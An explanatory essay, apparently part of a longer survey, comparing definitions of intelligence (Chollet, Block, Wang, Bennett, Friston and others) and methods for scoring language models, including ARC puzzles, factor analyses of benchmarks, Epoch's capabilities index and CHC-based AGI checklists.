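This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC puzzles in training. It doesn't show how much they helped, and Chollet and colleagues say they cannot tell. The availability of public puzzles does not guarantee a high score. A model that NVIDIA released in October 2026, long after the public puzzles came out, solved 22.7 per cent of ARC-AGI-1 and 1.9 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

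If the models did practise heavily, then by Chollet's definition their priors were large and their intelligence is lower than their scores suggest. But nobody outside the companies knows what the models practised, and nobody can calculate the priors. The same 95.8 per cent could come from a very efficient learner or from a mediocre one with enormous experience. Chollet raised this problem in 2019, and his test no longer avoids it.

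*PotARCin* (2026) examines whether a model that solves an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle has learned the rule as a skill it can reuse in closely related tasks. A person who understands the rule "keep the largest shape" can also say which of two answers follows it, or make up another example. A model that could only solve the original puzzle would have learned something narrower than the rule.

Very small systems cause the opposite difficulty. CompressARC, a network with only 76,000 adjustable numbers, starts from random values and learns only from the puzzle it is solving. It solves 20 per cent of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, in about 20 minutes each, and 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. Its designers built some knowledge of grids into its structure, but it has almost no priors or experience compared with a large language model. Chollet's formula might well rank it above models that solve nearly every puzzle.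 Someone who finds that ranking absurd thinks that a system's abilities are part of its intelligence, however it acquired them.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, considers the claim that current systems are artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they outperform an educated adult at many tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim under a performance-based definition but not under Chollet's. Aguilera Briones concludes that such definitions measure different quantities, so better evidence about what machines can do will not settle which to use.

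### Easy for people, hard for machines

In December 2024 Chollet offered a more practical test, saying that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. ARC Prize designs its puzzles on the same principle and replaces them when machines catch up.

Choosing tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines is a good way to find machines' weaknesses. It is a poor way to compare machines with people, because designers don't look equally hard for tasks that are easy for machines and impossible for people. The test also leaves out the priors and experience in Chollet's formula. A company could therefore pass it by training a system separately on everything that people find easy, although Chollet set out to exclude skill gained that way.

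ARC Prize has since tried to measure efficiency more directly. ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, consists of small games without instructions, and the score depends on how many moves a player needs. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* calls it the first formal measure of learning efficiency in the series, which implies that the first two tests did not formally measure the quality that Chollet's definition describes. When GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on the new test, ARC Prize still did not call the model AGI.

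## Intelligence as adaptation under limited knowledge and resources

Chollet's formula and Legg and Hutter's measure both leave out limits on computing power. Other researchers put limits on memory and time at the centre of the definition, because a system without them could look up the answer and would never need to learn or reason.

### The machine that looks everything up

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that converses by looking up its replies in a list. A large team of programmers lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keeps those in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To give the replies a consistent personality, the programmers might write whatever Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine picks at random from the listed conversations that begin with that sentence and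 prints the next line. After the judge's second remark, it picks again from the conversations that begin with all three lines.

The machine would pass an hour-long Turing test, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, that is because one of the programmers thought of it.

This is a problem for anyone who defines intelligence purely by behaviour. Block had first improved that definition as far as he could, replacing passing a test with the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might type. The machine has this capacity, so he concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. He allowed that Martians whose minds worked quite differently from ours could still be intelligent, as long as they weren't looking up their answers.

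Block expected critics to complain that he was changing the meaning of "intelligence". He replied with the case of a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does well against both by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone who finds this out stops thinking he is a genius, which shows that people already consider how a performance is produced before they call it intelligent.

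*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's flaw lies in its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. That would rescue the behavioural definition only if some kind of reply revealed the flaw, and Block's programmers could in principle correct any reply that did.

The more obvious objection is that nobody could build it. Block roughly estimates that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations. Storing only one reply to each thing the judge might type would reduce this to about 10^750, but the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms.

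Block answered that a definition has to hold for every possible case, including machines that could never be built. A defender could add that an intelligent system must avoid this explosion in the number of possibilities, but Block pointed out that this is already a condition on what happens inside the system. He was right, but a researcher who only wants to study real systems loses little by conceding the point.

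Vastola uses a similar example, a book that gives the best response to every situation its reader could face. On a rainy Wednesday just after a break-up, it might recommend ice cream, a short cry and a return to studying mathematics. Block denies that his own example is intelligent, but Vastola thinks the book obviously is. He also thinks it could never exist, because it would not fit in the observable universe even with a page on every atom, and its printers would have to know the results of future elections.

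In Vastola's view, limits on knowledge and resources explain why intelligence takes the form it does. There are 8,100 ways to add one two-digit number to another, and hardly anyone memorises them, because a short rule covers them all. A rule saves memory but takes time to apply, and people make mistakes with it. A system that isn't given a rule has to find one, which is learning. Vastola therefore adds "under constraints" to the physicist Max Tegmark's definition of intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals.

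The same limits restore most of the value of behavioural tests. If a real system copes with a wide enough range of situations that nobody foresaw, it can't be using a table of stored answers, so its behaviour is good evidence that it uses a better method. A table is still practical for a narrow test, since all 8,100 sums would fit easily on a phone, as would the answers to most published tests.

### Wang's definition

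In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. These are insufficient for a problem when the system either doesn't know a procedure that would solve it perfectly or lacks the resources to run one. For this to be a system's normal condition, the system has to be finite, work in real time and be open to new problems.

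Every real machine has finite resources, but Wang also wants an intelligent one to manage its own shortages. *A General Theory of Intelligence*, his online book, gives the example of a full disk, where the user, not the computer, usually decides what to delete. Working in real time means tasks can arrive at any moment and a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late. An ordinary program that needs three seconds to finish has no result after two seconds and no better result after seven. Openness means the system can't refuse a task because it lacks the skill, or ignore a fact because it contradicts its beliefs.

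These conditions exclude a pocket calculator because its memory, though very small, is enough for every sum it accepts. These conditions also separate Wang's position from the economist Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", the idea that people make decisions with limited time and information. A system could satisfy Simon's idea by taking on only the problems it can already solve.

Wang defines adaptation as a system using its past experience, within its own lifetime, to deal with the future. Evolution doesn't count, because mutations arise regardless of what an organism has experienced. An attempt to adapt counts even if it fails. A farmer who plants according to twenty years of weather has adapted, even if unprecedented weather ruins the next crop.

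Wang treats fixed ability as the opposite of intelligence, and calls it instinct in animals and computation in computers. A fixed ability is often better, because in surroundings that hardly change it is simpler and uses fewer resources. Intelligence has the advantage only where surroundings change in partly predictable ways, since neither helps when everything changes unpredictably.

Once a programmer has written a complete procedure for a problem, solving it no longer takes intelligence. Wang thinks this is why people stop calling a program AI once it works, and he thinks they are right to. Under his definition, as under Chollet's, the experienced surgeon therefore gets little credit for intelligence.

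Legg and Hutter used the example of a small-brained rat to reject limits of this kind. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, at least implicitly, and that few people would call it intelligent to check every possibility and pick the best, which is roughly how AIXI works. The rat is also a poor counterexample to Wang's definition, which doesn't count a small brain as evidence of intelligence. It only requires that a system's problems exceed its knowledge and resources, which is true of both rats and people.

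### What the commentators objected to

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a set of commentaries on Wang's paper in 2020. Thórisson (2020) wrote the most favorable one, *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, and considered the definition the most important anyone had proposed. He argued that even an hour's walk through a city involves too many interacting details for anyone to work out the responses in advance. But he thought "adaptation" was too loose a word, because sand also adapts to the shape of a bucket. He wanted to add that an intelligent system, unlike sand or evolution, can adapt within whatever constraints it or somebody else chooses, such as washing the dishes before noon without breaking any.

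Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepted Wang's definition as "a" definition but not "the" definition. He objected that nobody could understand it without reading two and a half pages of explanation, so it lacked the exactness that Wang, following Carnap, had asked for. He is right, but most short definitions would fail this test, including Legg and Hutter's informal one, which also needs pages to explain what counts as a wide range of environments.

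Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objected that Wang had defined intelligence and not AI, and that his definition was really a theory. Wang's paper contains both a definition and a theory. No experiment could refute his choice of what to call intelligence. But he also makes a claim that could be false, that several well-known human biases are inevitable in any system that adapts under limited knowledge and resources. He cites his own reasoning program, NARS, which reproduces some of these biases.

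The most serious objection comes from Crosby and Shevlin (2020), who thought in *Defining Artificial Intelligence* that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role in the definition. They argued that this would bring it closer to how people use the word "intelligent" for animals and human experts. If two investors revise their beliefs equally diligently and one loses money every year, most people would call the other more intelligent.

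Wang's 2019 paper explains that he left success out of his definition because the future may not resemble the past, however sensibly a system has learned from it. Legg and Hutter defended a similar principle with their example of the $10 notes. This is a good reason to ignore a single bad result, but a weaker reason to ignore a long run of them, which usually means that the investor has learned the wrong lessons.

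Wang's department has since produced a version meant to win wider agreement. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, defines general intelligence as adaptation to open environments with limited resources "according to certain principles". Xu deliberately leaves the principles unspecified so that researchers who disagree about them could still accept the definition.

### Bennett's objection to measuring software

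Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, also starts from adaptation. He objects that Legg and Hutter, and also Chollet, treat intelligence as a property of software, although software does nothing until something interprets it. Success depends on the program, the hardware that turns it into behaviour, and an environment that includes the people who judge the result.

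Suppose a program controls a robot at a fork in a path, and outputs a 1 whenever there is fuel on the left. With the same program, the robot refuels if its wiring turns a 1 into a left turn, and runs out of power if the wiring turns a 1 into a right turn. In an extreme case of this, Leike and Hutter showed that a suitable reference machine can make almost any agent look excellent. Bennett calls the mistake of judging a program apart from the hardware that interprets it "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought that the mind acted on the body through the pineal gland, because in Bennett's view AI researchers have only replaced the gland with a Turing machine.

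His conclusion that claims about software alone are pointless goes too far. If engineers put two programs in the same robot and one refuels more often, the difference comes from the programs. But the engineers can't assume that the better program would also do better in a different robot.

Bennett instead assesses the whole system. A body, its surroundings and its goals together make up a task, and one system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can and some others. This avoids weighting the tasks, but it leaves many pairs of systems unranked. A crow can't write a sonnet, and a language model on its own can't pull a grub out of a log, so neither is more adaptable than the other. Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts this kind of result. He points out that a property can allow comparisons without allowing measurement,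 because some pairs may not be comparable.

Bennett also disputes the preference for simplicity that Legg and Hutter built into their measure. He recommends choosing the least specific rule that does the job, even if another rule is shorter to write down. In experiments with binary arithmetic, this improved the rate of generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent compared with choosing the simplest rule. The effect is large, but binary arithmetic is a narrow subject, and the result doesn't show that the same preference would help a robot or an animal.

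### Cells that correct their mistakes

Bennett thinks living things adapt better than computers because they delegate control to their parts, down to individual cells. The biologist Michael Levin of Tufts University goes further and treats groups of cells as intelligent themselves. He borrows a test from the psychologist William James, who considered reaching the same goal by different means the sign of intelligence. In James's example, iron filings drawn to a magnet press for ever against a card placed in their way, while Romeo finds a way round a wall built between him and Juliet.

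In a similar experiment in 2012, Laura Vandenberg, Dany Adams and Levin disturbed the development of frog embryos so that the tadpoles had deformed faces, then tracked the shape and position of the facial parts for several months. The jaws and gill arches gradually moved back towards their normal places. Misplaced parts moved in ways that they do not move in a healthy tadpole, so the tissue was not just replaying a fixed sequence of movements. The researchers suggested that the tissue somehow measures its position relative to its neighbours and corrects the error.

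The tadpoles arguably pass James's test, but they less clearly pass Wang's. Correcting errors until a face looks normal doesn't require learning, and evolution may have supplied both the target and the method. Levin's work on flatworms comes closer to showing memory. After researchers briefly blocked the channels that connect neighbouring cells, pieces of flatworm grew a head at each end. When the researchers later cut these worms again in plain water, the new pieces also grew two heads, although the worms' genes had not changed. A past event had changed the tissue's target shape. However, it is hard to call this adaptation, because a second head has no obvious benefit for the worm.

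### Friston and the avoidance of surprise

Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, has a theory of what all such systems do. To stay alive, a fish has to stay within the small range of conditions that suit it, such as being in water. Friston describes this as avoiding surprise. An observation is surprising if the animal's internal model of the world makes it improbable. An observation with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3 bits, because 1/8 = 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2.

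Animals can't usually calculate surprise, because they would have to consider every possible cause of what they observe. Friston's free energy principle therefore uses a quantity that is easier to calculate and never smaller than the surprise:

free energy = surprise + error in the animal's beliefs about the cause

If the surprise is 3 bits and the error is 1 bit, the free energy is 4 bits. The fish can lower it to 3 bits through perception, by working out what it is looking at. It can also lower it through action, by swimming somewhere more familiar, where its observations have a probability of one in two and a surprise of only 1 bit. The principle thus explains perception and action as two ways of reducing free energy.

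In 2022 Brett Kagan, Friston and colleagues tested the idea on about 800,000 human or mouse neurons, which they grew on a grid of electrodes and connected to the video game Pong. Some electrodes signalled where the ball was, and the neurons' activity moved the paddle. The researchers gave no reward. When the paddle hit the ball, the neurons received a brief, predictable signal, and when it missed, they received several seconds of random noise. If neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, they should learn to hit the ball. The neurons improved within five minutes of play, though they never became good players. Neurons that got no feedback did not improve.

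This is striking evidence that a simple network can learn without anything resembling a reward. It is weaker evidence for Friston's principle, because there is a more ordinary explanation. Random noise may disrupt whatever pattern of activity came before a miss, leaving the successful patterns in place. Friston regards the principle as mathematics that an experiment can't refute, so only particular models based on it can fail.

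Critics also ask why an animal that avoids surprise doesn't sit in a dark room forever. Friston and his colleagues answer that animals expect to eat and explore, so a dark room would soon become very surprising. The answer works, but it treats the animal's goals as expectations, and the principle doesn't determine what those expectations are.

### Agüera y Arcas and prediction

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, also treats prediction as central to intelligence. In his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* he describes intelligence as the ability to model, predict and influence one's own future. He thinks it began with life, because anything that keeps itself going must act on predictions about its surroundings. He also thinks it grows when simpler systems combine into larger ones. On this account, language models, which learn by predicting text, continue the same process.

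In *Computational Life* (2024), he and his colleagues modeled how this could start. They filled a computer with thousands of short strings of random symbols and treated each string as a program in a variant of BF, the tiny language that Legg and Veness used for their test. The computer repeatedly joined two strings at random, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated them. At first almost nothing happened. In many runs, a string eventually appeared that could copy itself over its partner, and its copies soon took over. Nobody had written such a program or rewarded copying, and one could appear even without random mutations.

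The model shows that programs that act as if they had a purpose can arise from random ones, but not that they predict anything. A string can copy itself over whatever it meets without anticipating anything about it, so the step from copying to prediction still depends on Agüera y Arcas's wider argument.

### Is everything intelligent?

A common complaint about these accounts is that they make nearly everything intelligent. Vastola accepts this consequence and says that almost anything is intelligent to some extent. He counts bacteria as intelligent because they sense their surroundings and respond suitably.

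Defining intelligence this broadly need not be absurd. Everything has a temperature, and the concept is useful because we can measure temperature with thermometers. But nobody has a comparable instrument for the intelligence of a bacterium, a tadpole's jaw and a language model. Without one, we learn little about any of them by calling them all intelligent, so the definition does badly on Carnap's criterion of fruitfulness.

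The accounts also differ in how broadly they apply. James's test excludes a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl, because the marble stops at the first obstacle. Friston's principle, in its most general form, applies to anything that keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings. In 2018 Michael Kirchhoff, Friston and colleagues accepted that it covers even a pair of synchronized pendulum clocks. They therefore reserved "adaptive" for systems that model the future consequences of their own actions, which the clocks do not do. This distinction is sensible, but it does not follow from the principle alone.

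Calculators, clocks and pure instinct pose the least difficulty for Wang, because his definition excludes them. This agrees with how people usually talk about animals. Pothos and Widdows (2025) remark in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that we wouldn't call an individual pigeon intelligent for finding its way home over 100 kilometres, because pigeons in general can do this. But Wang needs to know how a system acquired an ability before he can say whether it shows intelligence. Biologists can find this out for pigeons by raising some in unfamiliar conditions, while finding it out for a language model requires knowing what was in its training data.

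### Does intelligence need a body?

Levin's tissues and Bennett's whole systems are physical, and many researchers have concluded that a program on a server can't be intelligent without a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026) disagree in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. They define intelligence by four properties: motivation, prediction, an understanding of cause and effect, and learning from experience. They argue that an agent could have each of these without being present in physical space.

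In their view, it does need grounding, meaning that its symbols refer consistently to something outside themselves. Prediction doesn't require grounding, since language models predict text extremely well from statistics alone, but the other three do. An agent can't prefer one state to another unless something gives the states a value, and it can't learn what causes what unless it acts and sees the results. A file system or a website can provide those results as well as a physical setting like a kitchen can.

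Ma and Narayanan's example is a language model that has to earn a set amount of money online by a deadline. It can write code, save notes to itself and sell small pieces of software, then do more of whatever pays best. A helpful person passes the checks that keep out bots and transfers the money, but only on the model's instructions. Ma and Narayanan think such an agent could complete tasks as complex as those the person could complete.

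The example is a little weaker because the agent relies on a helper for the steps that need a body. But a manager who gives all her instructions by telephone also relies on others for physical work, and nobody doubts her intelligence because of it. A bigger problem is that the four properties come from Ma and Narayanan's own definition. They concede that physical intuition may require a body, but reply that intelligence doesn't require physical intuition. Someone who studies how crows make tools would have no reason to accept that reply.

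Pothos and Widdows are explaining what combines with language to produce symphonies and scientific theories, and they list embodiment among the ingredients, with invention, complex inference and self-awareness. They also name the lack of a body as one of the two main limitations of current chatbots, along with an apparent lack of awareness. This seems to put them on the opposite side, but a body could be necessary for symphonies and scientific theories but not for more ordinary intelligence.

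They also suggest why the idea of a mind without a body seems so natural to educated people. For centuries, European schools and examinations rewarded writing over manual skill, so a person who could describe a broken boiler and order the parts was considered more intelligent than the person who mended it.

Bennett's position is closer to Ma and Narayanan's than their slogans suggest. Both deny that a program can be intelligent in isolation, and both want it to act in an environment that responds to its actions. They differ over what connects the program to its environment. Ma and Narayanan say that a computer's physical form doesn't influence its computations. Bennett could accept that and still insist that the form affects what the computations achieve, as the wiring did in the robot at the fork. The tools and permissions that developers give an online agent play the same role as that wiring,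 so the same model may earn the money with one set and fail with another.

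## Human ability tests applied to language models

Neither Wang's definition nor Bennett's produces a score for a language model. AI researchers have borrowed two methods from psychologists, who have been scoring people for more than a century. Some run a factor analysis on the scores of many models, much as Spearman did with schoolchildren, to see whether models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Others score a single language model on each of the broad abilities in the CHC model.

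### Is there a g for models?

Factor analysis needs many test-takers, so it became practical only once there were dozens of capable language models. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks from HELM, a large standard set of tasks for comparing models. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) and reasoning. These explained 33, 31 and 17 per cent of the variance, respectively. Burnell, Hao and colleagues concluded that models have several abilities rather than one, although their statistical model fitted the data poorly, as they expected with so few test-takers.

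Ilić and Gignac (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They analysed the scores of 591 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. Every correlation between tests was positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor explained 66 per cent of the variance. For people, they put the average correlation at 0.45 to 0.50, higher than Procopio's 0.30 but still well below 0.73.

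The two results conflict less than they seem to. The average correlation in Burnell's data was 0.56, so a single factor with similar loadings on every test would also have explained more than half the variance in that data. Burnell's factors also correlated with one another; the correlation between comprehension and reasoning was 0.51. In human data, correlations like that are the usual reason for placing a general factor, g, above the broad abilities.

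The choice of tests probably explains much of the remaining difference. Burnell's set included pure text prediction tasks. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at text prediction, which lowers the correlation between the two abilities. Ilić and Gignac had no such tasks, and their three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or more, so those tests measured nearly the same thing. They acknowledge that the lack of spatial tests may have inflated their general factor. They also point out that some of their tests had thousands of questions, which makes scores unusually reliable and correlations higher. Among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63.

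Later studies have mostly found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a weaker general factor. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, applied principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to newer benchmarks. The main component explained about half the variance. Another component, of borderline statistical significance, was associated with high scores on computer use and office work, and low scores on vision and the hardest mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, so Epoch named it "Claudiness".

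In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the general factor had changed over time. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, the main component explained 90 per cent of the variance. On a set of four benchmarks, it explained 92 per cent among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64 per cent among models from late 2024 onwards. Krakauer suggests that models began to specialise when developers trained some of them to reason at length.

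| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31% and 17% (three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% (general factor) |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% (one factor) |
| Epoch AI | – | up to 39 | about 50% (main component) |
| Krakauer, all periods | 19 | 5 | 90% (main component) |
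| Krakauer, late 2024 onwards | 4 | 4 | 64% (main component) |

The fall to 64 per cent is weak evidence because it rests on four models, and Krakauer says a sample that small can't confirm a second factor. High scores could also explain the fall. By late 2024 the best models were close to full marks on some of these benchmarks, and correlations shrink when test-takers hardly differ, as happens when an employer has hired only high scorers.

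### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Benchmarks go out of date quickly, so a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no useful test in common. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index gets round this by merging 41 benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method, which gives each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty on the same scale. An S-shaped curve connects them:

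expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get half the marks.

Suppose model A scores 50 per cent on an easy benchmark, and model C scores 88 per cent on a hard one. Comparing them requires a model that has taken both, such as model B, which scores 88 per cent on the easy one and 50 per cent on the hard one. If s is 0.2 for both benchmarks, going from 50 to 88 per cent corresponds to 10 points of capability, so B is 10 points above A, and C is 10 points above B. The curve also predicts that C, which never took the easy benchmark, would score about 98 per cent on it.

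The index works as well as it does because benchmark scores are so strongly correlated. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. But the size of a point on the index depends on the curve Epoch chose. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares this with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as the step from 85 to 100. The index is therefore better evidence of which model is ahead than of whether progress has doubled in speed.

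### Why models have a common factor

A general factor among models could reflect their release dates rather than a general ability. Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and this alone produces high correlations. In a hypothetical sample, half the models date from 2022 and average 30 per cent on each of two benchmarks, while the other half date from 2025 and average 80 per cent on both. Within each year, the two scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. Across the whole sample, they correlate at 0.86.

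Epoch AI warns that this explains some of the high correlations in its own data. Psychologists would get the same effect if they tested children aged 4 to 16 together, because older children would have larger vocabularies, better memories and bigger feet. They avoid it by comparing people of the same age. Comparing models of the same age is harder, as Krakauer's group of four shows.

In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Size may well be a common cause of higher scores across tests, but developers who can afford a very large model can usually also afford more data and training, so the correlation doesn't isolate the effect of size. Models also learn from much of the same text. If an encyclopedia and a physics textbook are in every model's training data, models that absorb more of the data will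 do better at both history and physics.

A more important difference is that developers want high scores. Companies know which benchmarks their customers look at and work on all of them, whereas nobody designs a child to do well on every part of an IQ test. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and the scores rise together because companies pay for all of that work.

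Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. An unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for would be a better test. If scores on it correlated strongly with scores on other benchmarks, that would favour the deep world. As with Chollet's puzzles, though, outsiders can't tell what developers have trained the models on.

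A general factor among people doesn't establish a single cause either, as Thomson and the mutualism researchers showed. But psychologists can rule out the explanation that every child was coached in every subject, with the amount of coaching set by a budget. Companies develop language models in roughly that way, training each model on many subjects by an amount that depends on its budget.

Ilić and Gignac named their factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether models show intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and practised skill. Gignac and Szodorai had earlier proposed using the term AGI for the positive manifold, the tendency of scores on different tests to rise and fall together. By that definition, a group of weak models could have AGI if their scores did this. Most people use AGI to mean ability comparable to a person's, which a factor analysis of models alone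 cannot measure because its sample includes no people.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. One of them, the psychologist Kevin McGrew, had earlier combined Carroll's model with Cattell and Horn's to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) model. They took ten areas from the CHC model's broad abilities, gave each 10 per cent of the total score, and adapted tasks from human tests.

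| Area | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each area is divided into smaller parts. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction, 2 each for deduction and for understanding what other people believe, and 1 each for planning and for working out an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-5 lost two points on induction and the point for working out the rule. The test has no fixed set of questions, and anyone can grade a model with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two graders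 may give the same model different marks.

Both models scored zero for memory storage, the most striking result. Neither could recall what somebody had told it the day before unless the earlier conversation was still in its input. Hendrycks and colleagues call this amnesia. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100 per cent was unlikely within a year.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not seem to have scored any newer models. In August 2026 their website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November 2026 the paper *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still relied on the original table. The 57 per cent score is for a model from 2025 and is a poor guide to current ones.

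The total also depends on how the areas are weighted. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20 per cent, as they might in a school, and the other seven areas shared the remaining 40 per cent equally, GPT-5's total would rise to 74 per cent. Its 29 points in the three school subjects would become 58, and its 28 points in the other areas would become 16. If the three kinds of memory counted for 20 per cent each instead, its total would fall to 44 per cent.

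| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27% | 57% |
| 20% for each school subject | 41% | 74% |
| 20% for each kind of memory | 24% | 44% |

GPT-5 did at least as well as GPT-4 in every area, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. But the weights determine whether GPT-5 counts as most of the way to AGI or less than halfway. The CHC model doesn't supply them, because it describes how people's abilities correlate, not how much each one matters. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but accept that other choices could be reasonable.

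Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to add the scores together, which lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, even though they compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. They recommend publishing all ten scores because a model could reach 90 per cent while remembering nothing. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes replacing the average so that strengths can't offset weaknesses. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, would give both models zero because each scored zero for memory storage.

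### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

In March 2026, Google DeepMind proposed a different checklist in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper's first author, Ryan Burnell, had led the 2023 factor analysis, and Shane Legg, co-inventor of the universal measure, was a co-author. The paper lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. It adds problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the others.

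One proposal is to give people and AI systems the same unpublished tasks under the same conditions. The people would be a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school. A system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of these people it beats. The scores would not be combined into a total, so nobody would have to decide how much weight each faculty gets.

This gives scores a clearer meaning than Hendrycks's points, but no system has been scored yet. The paper shows profiles only for imaginary systems, because good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition don't yet exist. Beating the median person in all ten faculties is also harder than it sounds, because few people do it. If the faculties correlated at 0.5 with one another and scores followed a normal curve, only one adult in eleven would be above the median in all of them.

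The two proposals disagree most sharply about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard using a search engine to correct a model's false memories, or a very long input to replace lasting memory, as a "contortion" that hides a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because companies often don't disclose how the parts fit together. A model that keeps notes in a file could then do well on memory. They admit it is awkward that this makes intelligence depend on the harness, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Bennett would not find this awkward, since he thinks only whole systems can be intelligent.

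### Does the same test measure the same thing?

Both checklists rely on the assumption that a task which measures an ability in people also measures it in machines. Psychologists call this a question of construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is said to measure. Someone who can repeat a long string of digits probably has a good short-term memory for other things too. A language model can copy out the digits because the whole string stays in its input while it answers. GPT-4's full marks for working memory with text are therefore little evidence of how it would perform on a task that strains a person's memory.

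Experts can disagree about which ability a task measures. In HellaSwag, a common benchmark, a model must choose the most plausible continuation of a short scene, such as a woman trying to wash a dog. Burnell's 2023 team classified it as domain knowledge, while Ilić and Gignac classified it as fluid reasoning. In Ilić and Gignac's data, HellaSwag scores correlated at 0.95 with a reading test, but at only 0.45 with one of their other tests of fluid reasoning. They had expected their 12 tests to form four groups from the CHC model of human abilities, but those groups did not appear. Categories of human ability may therefore be the wrong way to divide up what language models can do.

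Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues for better ways to test language models. Science News' *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* reports her point that a model can beat people on a benchmark named after an ability without beating them at the ability itself. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she argues that researchers should study models as psychologists study babies and animals, who also can't be assumed to think like adult humans. She published six principles for doing this in *AI Magazine* in 2026.

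Her model for a good experiment is the investigation of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. In 1904 an official inquiry judged the ability genuine, since Hans succeeded even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner's face or when the questioner didn't know the answer. He had been watching for tiny changes of expression that showed him when to stop tapping, which more or harder arithmetic questions would not have revealed.

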